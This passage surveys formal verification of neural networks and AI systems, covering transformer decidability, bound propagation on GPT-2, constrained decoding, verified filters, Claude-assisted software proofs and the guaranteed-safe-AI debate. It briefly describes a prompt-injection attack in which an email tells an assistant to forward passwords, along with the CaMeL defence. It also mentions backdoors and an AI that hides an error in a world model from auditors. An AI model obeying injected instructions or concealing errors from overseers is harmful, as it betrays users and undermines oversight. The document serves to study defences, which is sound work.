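A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. For each token, a layer then scores every token in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' numbers. This step is called attention. A small feedforward network processes the result for each token separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. Models that generate text usually let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

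### Texts of any length

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a transformer output 1, which is one of the simplest questions about a transformer. If 1 means "accept", proving that the answer is no certifies that the transformer never accepts anything. The paper considers encoders, which read a whole text and return one result, as a spam filter does.

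In an idealised setting, this question is undecidable. Three features together cause this:

- The text can have any length.
- The embedding contains the exact position of each token, however large the number.
- Attention can pick out a single token exactly, because all the weight goes to the tokens with the highest score.

The proof uses a tile puzzle like the one in the table of complexity classes, but with no limit on the grid's size. A text lists the tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The transformer accepts the text if all neighbouring tiles match. For a tile in the third row, the neighbour in the previous row is two tokens back, and for a tile in the hundredth row it is 99 tokens back, so the transformer needs exact positions and exact attention to find it. Rows of tiles can encode the successive steps of a computer program, which makes the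 puzzle as hard as deciding whether a program ever stops.

A program that tries every text in order of length will eventually find an accepted text if there is one. But a certificate requires confirming that no accepted text exists, which no program can do in every case. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the theorem still allows sound verifiers that sometimes return "unknown".

The question remains undecidable if precision is limited but the number of bits can still grow with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable if the length itself is limited, because there are then only finitely many texts to check. With a limit of n tokens, the problem is NP-complete if running time is measured relative to n, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured relative to the number of digits in n. For example, a limit of a million tokens has only seven digits, but a counterexample could be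 a million tokens long.

Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, even for texts of any length. With b bits there are only 2ᵇ numbers, so position information must eventually repeat, and attention cannot single out one token in an arbitrarily long text. This has much the same effect as a length limit. The problem is in NEXPTIME for the repeating position codes that are common in practice. Sälzer and colleagues prove NEXPTIME-hardness only for a broader class that allows arbitrary embeddings, so the problem might be easier for the common codes.

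Where NEXPTIME-hardness does hold, it rules out a polynomial-time method even if P = NP, unlike the hardness results for ReLU networks.

Every deployed model has a limited context and limited precision, so certifying it is decidable in principle. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length prompts. A verifier would have to rule out nearly all of them in large groups. The theorems imply that no method can do this efficiently for every transformer, though trained ones may be easier to certify.

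### Quantised networks

Developers often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with few bits to save memory. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that quantisation does not make output bounds easier to certify in the worst case. Reachability is still NP-complete for feedforward networks with fixed precision.

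When a network has a fixed number of inputs with a fixed number of bits each, a counterexample is short, and anyone can check it by running the network with the same rounding. For a transformer with fixed precision, the shortest counterexample might be an exponentially long text. This is why fixed precision leads to NP for networks with a fixed number of inputs but to NEXPTIME for transformers.

Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that one verification problem for quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. Alsmann and colleagues attribute this to the specifications rather than to quantisation, which some researchers had held responsible. The specifications could describe individual bits and so express more than linear inequalities. But Alsmann and colleagues' own results show that the problem remains NP-complete with such specifications if the precision is fixed. The PSPACE-hardness applies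 when the precision is a separate part of the problem, as when someone receives a network and chooses later how many bits to run it with.

### Products of uncertain quantities

An attention score is a sum of products q × k, where q comes from one token and k from another. If both tokens can change, both factors are uncertain. Products of two uncertain factors also appeared when the weights were uncertain, and they moved the problem from co-NP to ∀ℝ.

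Bound propagation needs flat bounds, and the product of two variables is a saddle-shaped surface. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid lower bounds are

q × k ≥ −q − k − 1 and q × k ≥ q + k − 1.

Suppose both factors equal the same input x. The product is x², which is never below 0. The first bound becomes −2x − 1, which is −3 at x = 1, and the second becomes 2x − 1, which is −3 at x = −1. Even simple interval arithmetic does better, bounding the product between −1 and 1.

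Earlier transformer verifiers always used the first bound. Using the larger of the two at each point would never give less than −1, but the result has a bend, and keeping every bend would make the number of pieces grow exponentially. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express the combination with a ReLU. For two bounds a and b,

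max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

A verifier can then replace the ReLU with a line of adjustable slope α, as it would in an ordinary network, which gives the blend (1 − α)a + αb. This blend is again linear. With α = ½, the two bounds for x² blend into the constant −1.

Liu and colleagues choose the slopes either by a fixed rule or by optimisation. They tested both versions on ten small transformers that classify sentiment, including TinyBERT, with 140 tasks each. Their bounds were tighter than the earlier ones on most tasks but took longer to compute.

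The blended bound of −1 is still below the true minimum of 0. Splitting can remove all such errors in a ReLU network, but no number of splits makes a product linear. The largest gap between q × k and one of the flat bounds is the width of q's range times the width of k's range. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to a quarter, but produces four cases and leaves some error in each.

### Softmax and normalisation

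The function that converts scores into weights is called softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so every weight depends on every score. A verifier that bounds the weights separately loses the fact that they add up to 1. Suppose three weights have these ranges:

| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.5 |
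| Third | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first token always gets the most attention, although the ranges alone would allow the second to tie with it at 0.5. The weights must sum to 1 and the third is at least 0.1, so the second can be at most 0.4 when the first is 0.5. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the constraint on the sum to tighten bounds on attention. They can skip softmax when they only need to know which token gets the most attention, because the highest score always gets the highest weight.

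Transformers also normalise each token's numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If a loose bound allows the standard deviation to be almost zero, the computed range for the result becomes enormous. On BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, interval arithmetic gave ranges about 10¹⁵ wide after this step. These ranges can be capped because, after normalisation, the squares of a token's d numbers add up to at most d and the numbers themselves add up to 0, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For GPT-2, where d is 768, the limit is about 27.7 before the layer rescales the numbers.

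### Error that grows with depth

Loose bounds from one layer become wide ranges in the next, where attention multiplies them together. If the ranges of q and k both double, the largest error in their product quadruples.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a four-layer transformer with only eight numbers per token. They tried to prove that the most attended token stays the same when every number in the input changes by up to 0.005. Bounding one layer after another proved 12.5% of these claims in the third layer and none in the fourth. Random samples and attacks found no counterexamples to 95% and 80% of them, so most of the unproved claims were probably true.

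A cruder method finds the largest factor by which each layer can enlarge a change in its input, then multiplies these factors together. For the first three layers of this network, the factors were 20.3, 9.4 and 11.6, for a combined factor of about 2,200. If each of GPT-2's 12 layers had a factor of 10, the combined factor would be a trillion, which is too large for a useful certificate.

### Bounds for GPT-2

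To avoid this build-up, Zhang and colleagues approximate several layers at once by a linear function, using the slopes at the original input, and add a margin for the approximation error. They used this method to try to show that GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, keeps the same most probable next token when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes by up to ε. The table gives the results for 50 prompts.

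| ε | "Certified" | Not broken by samples or attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each prompt took about 22 seconds, but the results are estimates rather than certificates because the margin comes from sampling. For example, to check the tokens outside the 20 most probable, the program applies 20 random changes to the prompt, measures how far the model's last internal values move, and doubles the largest movement. The true maximum could be larger than this doubled value.

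An earlier version used a multiplier of 1.5. After an attack broke two of the cases that version had certified, Zhang and colleagues raised the multiplier to 2, which lowered the success rate at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They found no failures after that, but they had chosen the new multiplier to remove the failures in these same tests.

The paper calls the method sound because it can always fall back on a fully proved margin, but the results would be certificates only if the program used that margin. In one test on the four-layer network, the proved margin was 249 and the sampled one was 0.22. With the proved margin, the method would probably certify almost nothing on GPT-2.

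Another result in the paper gives a more direct reason for doubt. One type of claim tested was that a token keeps at least 20% of the attention it competes for. In GPT-2's first layer, with changes of up to 0.005, the method reported certifying 85.4% of 480 such claims, but sampling and attacks found counterexamples to all but 44.8%. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least 40% of the claims were reported as certified despite having counterexamples. A sound verifier cannot certify more claims than survive an attack, yet Zhang and colleagues present the higher figure as an advantage of their method.

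Linear bounds are more elaborate than interval arithmetic, but they were looser on the same layer. With changes of up to 0.001, interval arithmetic on whole attention scores proved that the most attended token stays the same in 52.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for linear bounds. Linear bounds had done better on the tiny transformers. An attention score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products, and the linear method bounds each product separately, which ignores the cancellation between them.

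### How far this is from frontier scale

The largest networks in the 2026 competition are about as large as GPT-2, but the benchmarks make them manageable in other ways. VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 problems let only a single pixel change, and the time limit averages 20 minutes per problem. The cGAN benchmark uses networks that generate a picture of a vehicle at a given distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. These networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some contain a transformer, but all have only five inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 cGAN problems.

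The transformer benchmark is much smaller. Its two networks classify images by splitting them into patches and treating each patch as a token. The developers of α,β-CROWN kept the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, and replaced the usual normalisation with a kind that only multiplies by and adds constants after training. Each of the 200 problems allows changes of up to 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds.

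Open-weight language models had reached about a trillion parameters by July 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. The last column of the table compares a model of that size with the networks above.

| Network | Parameters | Tests | A trillion parameters is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition's vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 problems | At least 13 million |
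| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 21 problems with five inputs | At least 15,000 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 50 prompts, estimated bounds | 8,000 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 problems | 7,000 |

The factors understate the difference for some claims and overstate it for others. A transformer with more layers accumulates more error, and longer prompts contain more uncertain quantities. On the other hand, Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. That saves computation when the model runs, but a small change in the input can change which parameters it uses, so a verifier would have to cover every selection that the allowed inputs can cause.

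### What more accelerators can do

A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, enough to fill about 83 of the 24-gigabyte graphics cards that most tools used in the competition. Verification also needs memory for the bounds. Developers already divide large models among many processors for training, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* applies two of their methods to bound propagation.

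Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculations among processors. On a network with one hidden layer and about 1.1 billion weights, using two processors instead of one reduced peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, tight bounds for the units in the middle would require constant communication between the processors, so the program uses interval arithmetic there. The bounds remained sound but became looser. They were almost unchanged with two layers, but off by up to about 6 with four layers and nearly 800 with six.

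Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights among processors, which assemble each layer's weights just before using them and discard them afterwards. Every calculation is the same as on a single processor, so the bounds are bitwise identical. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

More processors can therefore make a large network fit into memory, but they compute the same bounds, which are just as loose. If the verifier cannot prove a claim because errors have built up over many layers, it will fail on any number of processors unless it uses better bounds or splits the problem into cases.

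If every split during branch and bound doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as many processors can handle only about ten more splits in the same time. Memory is also a problem. The adjustable slopes stored for individual units took up more memory than the weights, so dividing up the weights reduced only part of the memory use.

### What a small change means for text

For images, ε has a natural meaning, since a change of 2/255 produces another image that looks almost the same. For text, a small change to an embedding usually produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any text. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary. The closest pair differed by at most 0.030 in any coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour was 0.106. A certificate for changes of 0.002 therefore doesn't cover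 replacing even one token, and applies only to attackers who can alter the embeddings directly rather than just the text.

An engineer could choose an ε large enough to include synonyms. As with triggers, the claim might then fail only at points that don't correspond to any text. The box could also contain words with different meanings, since the embeddings of opposites are often close together.

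A more precise choice is to start from actual rewordings. Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and built a region containing all five and every blend of them. The lengths must match because adding a word to one paraphrase would shift every later word to a new position. The safeNLP benchmark avoids this problem by reducing each sentence to a single list of numbers. Its rewordings come from letter and word changes and from paraphrases written by a language model, so each box depends on which rewordings happened to be generated.

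If the set of texts is small enough, an engineer can certify a property without computing bounds by running the model on every text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 100 million variants that differ in one token. At a dollar per million tokens, running the model on all of them costs about $100,000. About 5 × 10¹⁵ variants differ in two tokens, and running the model on those would cost about five trillion dollars.

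### Long responses and tools

An output bound for a classifier covers one run of the network, but a language model runs once for every token it generates, and each run depends on the tokens before it. One way to certify a whole response is to prove that no allowed change to the prompt alters any token. If a verifier succeeds for each token with probability 98%, independently of the others, it would certify 67% of 20-token responses and about one in 25,000 500-token responses.

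Requiring identical responses is also much stricter than necessary, because a refusal can be worded in many ways. If the model samples tokens at random, the claim has to be about probabilities, like the bounds that BEAVER computes.

Some useful requirements on text have exact definitions. Sälzer and colleagues give the example that every key from one list must be followed by a value from another, which a short program can check. No such program exists for "the response doesn't help anyone build a weapon". An engineer can use a second neural network as a judge and try to prove that none of the first network's responses gets a dangerous score. The certificate would then cover only the judge's scores, so it wouldn't rule out a dangerous response that the judge mistakenly scores as safe.

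Tools make both parts of the specification harder to state. A model that reads web pages or emails receives text from people the developer doesn't control, so the allowed inputs have to include anything those people might write. The harm is often an event outside the model, such as the loss of a file. A guarantee that the model never writes "rm" would not rule out that loss, because the model could delete the file with another command or write a program that deletes it.

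To prove that no file is ever lost, a verifier would therefore also need a formal description of what every available command does. If the model can run arbitrary code, the verifier must also reason about arbitrary programs, which makes the problem undecidable unless their running time or memory is limited. With a limit, the problem is decidable, but the verifier must account for every sequence of model outputs, commands and results that the limit allows.

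## Guarantees from design, small components and surrounding software

If an engineer cannot prove that a model will never write a command that deletes files, they can run its commands in an account with read-only access to those files. As long as the operating system enforces this restriction, the files are safe whatever the model writes. Proving this requires analyzing the operating system but not the model's weights.

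### Guarantees that hold for any weights

Earlier sections gave simple examples of guarantees by design, such as clipping a score, removing an input, and allowing only nonnegative weights on certain paths. For language models, a common method is constrained decoding, in which software limits the tokens the model can choose from.

Suppose a model handles incoming email and may answer only "archive now" or "report now". Before each token, the software sets the probability of every token that would lead away from these two responses to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token at random. The proof that every finished response is allowed has three steps:

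1. The empty text is the beginning of an allowed response.
2. If the text so far is the beginning of an allowed response, the software adds only tokens that keep it so.
3. The software permits the end marker only after a complete response.

The same proof works for a model with a trillion parameters and for one with random weights. More complicated formats need a larger table of permitted tokens. A format with 50 states, each recording what the text so far allows next, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs a table with five million entries, which a computer can check in about a second.

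The proof has to cover some edge cases in the software. A length limit could cut off a response halfway. The model could also give every permitted token a probability that rounds to zero, and rescaling would then divide by zero.

The proof doesn't show that the model chooses the right response, and the restriction can make its choices worse. Suppose the model starts with "archive" 90% of the time, then continues with "nothing" 99% of the time and "now" 1% of the time. It starts with "report" the other 10% of the time, then continues with "now" 90% of the time. Without the restriction, it would usually write "archive nothing". If the restriction allows "archive now" but not "archive nothing", the model writes "archive now" 90% of the time, so the software archives messages that the model would have left in place.

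The software could instead let the model write freely and discard every forbidden response. This guarantees the same format, but "report now" would make up 91% of the accepted responses, since the model writes it 9% of the time and "archive now" only 0.9%. However, the model would need about ten attempts per message.

Design can guarantee even the absence of triggers, which has the hardest worst case of the five properties. When an attacker controls t in the message scorer, t = 0 is a trigger. Suppose a rule outside the network flags every message with w of at least 0.95. The rule then flags a message with w = 1 for every t, so no trigger exists under Wurm's definition, whatever the weights are. This guarantee is easy to prove because it protects only the messages that the rule covers. Setting t = 0 still hides every message with a smaller w, and the rule also flags harmless messages about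 weapons.

### Withholding text that a model has to read

Developers can't remove an input that the model needs. An email assistant, for example, has to read emails, and an attacker can send one containing instructions, such as a request to forward the user's passwords. This attack is called prompt injection.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues present CaMeL, a system designed to limit such attacks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and only returns values the program needs, such as the date of a meeting. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and blocks any action that would break a stated policy.

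An email therefore cannot add a step to the program, however either model responds to it. This guarantee resembles non-interference, with the emails as the inputs that must have no effect, but it covers only the program's steps. An email could still change a value, for example by making the second model return the wrong date. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark for assistants, compared with 84% for a system without this protection.

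All these guarantees apply to a whole system rather than to the network alone. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that if a developer publishes a model's weights, an adversary can run the model without its filters. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still rely on such a guarantee, as long as nobody steals the weights.

### Verifying a small filter

A developer can also verify a small network that works alongside a large one, such as the safeNLP classifier, which sorts sentences using numbers that a language model computes. The classifier's 4,000 parameters would be one part in 250 million of a trillion-parameter model. α,β-CROWN answered every query about the classifier. The time limits for these queries could average at most 20 seconds under the rules that Ladner and colleagues describe.

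Write e for the part of the system that turns a message into 30 numbers, and f for the classifier. For a threatening message x, the certificate proves that

for every z in the box B, f(z) = "dangerous".

The engineer would like to know that

for every rewording x′ of x, f(e(x′)) = "dangerous".

To get from the first claim to the second, the engineer must also prove that e(x′) lies in B for every rewording. This requires bounding the language model's output, so the computationally demanding part of the problem remains.

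Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty. If 3,000 random rewordings all fall in B, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that at most one rewording in a thousand falls outside it. But running the classifier on the same 3,000 rewordings would give the same limit on wrong verdicts without a certificate. The certificate is more useful when the 30 numbers vary for other reasons, such as rounding on different hardware, because it covers all small variations.

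The classifier also can't recover information that e has discarded. If a threat and a harmless sentence produce the same 30 numbers, they get the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. An attacker can search for threats whose numbers resemble those of harmless sentences, and no proof about f alone rules out such threats.

Some filters are even simpler, such as a linear classifier that takes a large model's internal activity as input. If each input can change by up to ε, the classifier's score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For example, if that sum is 50 and ε = 0.02, a score of 2 cannot fall below 1. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even with thousands of inputs. As before, the hard part is proving that rewording a message changes the internal activity by no more than ε.

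### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

Most verifiers use a network's weights but no knowledge of how the network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out the algorithm the weights implement. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no feedforward network, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

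The goal was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. Running the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

The models paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues can use a shortcut. They prove that if such a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. For the input (5, 12, 40, 9), the simpler inputs all keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 9, as in (5, 5, 40, 9) and (12, 12, 40, 9).

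The work for this proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size but only with the square of the input length. Extending the proof from inputs of four numbers to inputs of 20 would take 25 times as much work, although the number of possible inputs would rise from 17 million to about 10³⁶.

The table shows average results for several of the 102 proof strategies in the paper. The last three avoid cubic growth by bounding more parts of the model separately.

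| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Quadratic for attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. However, it proves only that the error rate is at most 4.69%, while the true rate is 0.08%.

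The averaging trick reduces the error from bounding parts separately. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of y + (z − y), where y runs from 0 to 10 and z from 0 to 0.1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because y can then be 0 in the first term and 10 in the second. Moving the −y into the first term before minimising gives the true answer, 0. In general, the trick moves a term's average dependence on the shared variable into the other term before minimising.

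The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In the matrix that sets how much attention each number gets, the component for the number's size is about 620 times as large as the next one, so ignoring the others changes little. But this matrix is a product of four smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified each factor separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the error bounds in compact proofs for deep models would grow as they do in ordinary bound propagation.

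Later researchers have mostly used the method to test explanations of small networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The task has only 14,400 inputs, so the saving is small in absolute terms too.

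### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster than proofs about neural networks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on compact proofs, helped write it.

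The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many random inputs and watch for crashes. The team turned each test's expected outcome into a formal property of the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, whereas verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, an earlier landmark, took 20 person-years.

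The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program called the Rocq kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that automatic checking makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since the checker rejects any mistake and the model can try again.

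In the worst case, general programs are harder to verify than ReLU networks. Whether an arbitrary program ever crashes is undecidable, whereas checking an output bound on a ReLU network is a co-NP problem. Yet no verifier can handle a frontier model, while Claude could verify many real programs. The worst case matters less for these programs because their programmers had reasons to believe they would work, and a proof can make those reasons precise.

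An argument of a few lines can prove that a loop copying a message into a 1,000-byte buffer never writes outside it, whatever the message's length. The loop keeps a counter i, which starts at 0. It copies a byte only if i is less than 1,000, then adds 1 to i. So i is at most 1,000 at the start of every round, and no byte lands outside the buffer. Programs also consist of functions, so we can prove what one function does and reuse the result wherever other code calls it.

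Such an argument is rarely available for trained weights. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors on examples, and nobody writes down what each unit is for. A network's mechanism may also work only approximately, as in the transformers that picked the largest of four numbers, so the exact claim is often false. In a program, a failed proof often points to a bug that someone can fix. Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs in the libraries, according to OpenNET, and could then prove the repaired code correct. But changing a few weights to correct a network's answer on one input may change its answers on many others.

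A compiled program is harder to read than its source code but keeps enough structure for a proof. Verifying it removes the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers the entire run of a Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers.

The no-crash proofs cover only the tested entry points, on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that a library computes the right result. Keles (2026) notes more generally in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that verified systems can still have bugs. For an AI system, similar proofs could establish that every response passes through a filter, or that the model's commands cannot reach files outside a given folder. They would not prove that the filter recognises dangerous responses.

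### Proving which model answered

A certificate for one network is of little use if the provider runs another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. The provider first commits to a model, which fixes its weights without publishing them. The provider can then attach a short cryptographic proof to each response, showing that the committed model produced it.

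The claim covers a single computation rather than every possible input, so proving it requires no search through cases. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is too much for most everyday use but could be acceptable for an occasional audit. The proof establishes where a response came from, but not whether it is safe. If the committed model contains a backdoor, its harmful responses will also have valid proofs.

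### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers build safety cases from three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

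In one version of the idea, the AI system proposes an action or a plan, and a separate gatekeeper allows the proposal only with a proof that it is safe. This works however opaque the AI system is, because the verifier doesn't have to analyse a trillion weights.

For example, suppose that in an insulin pump's world model, one unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 30 to 70 mg/dL, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay at 70 or above. If the current value is g, a gatekeeper can permit any dose up to (g − 70)/70 units. At g = 200, the limit is about 1.86 units, which lowers blood sugar by at most 130. The proof takes one line and holds whichever network proposes the dose.

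The proof is correct, but this pump could kill someone. Insulin takes hours to act, so blood sugar may still be near 200 when the network requests a second dose, and the gatekeeper would allow another 1.86 units. Together, the two doses could lower blood sugar by up to 260. The world model mistakenly leaves out insulin that is still working from earlier doses, and checking the proof could not have revealed this.

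Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect such gaps to be typical. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world.

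Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a perfect world model. They ask for quantitative guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm, and a world model can include its own uncertainty. The pump's model does this by giving a range of 30 to 70 instead of a single number. If the upper end were 100, the largest permitted dose at g = 200 would fall from 1.86 to 1.3 units. Allowing for more uncertainty therefore preserves the guarantee but makes the system less useful.

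This reply works for uncertainty that the modellers know about. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million if the world model is adequate, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall probability of harm could then be slightly above 1%, and a better proof could reduce only the one-in-a-million part.

Rapid progress on software proofs supports the critics' view of where the difficulty lies. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this part of the job, but the pump has the same problem. However, easier proofs also make the approach more practical wherever good models already exist, as they do for many machines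 and computer systems.

Defenders also expect AI systems to help write world models, which people would then audit. This approach may work for a power grid, where engineers can compare a model's predictions with measurements. It is less convincing for a general assistant, whose main effect is what people do after reading its responses. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of how millions of readers will act on a piece of text. Auditors could also find it hard to notice an error in such a model, especially if the AI system that wrote the model had a reason to hide the error.
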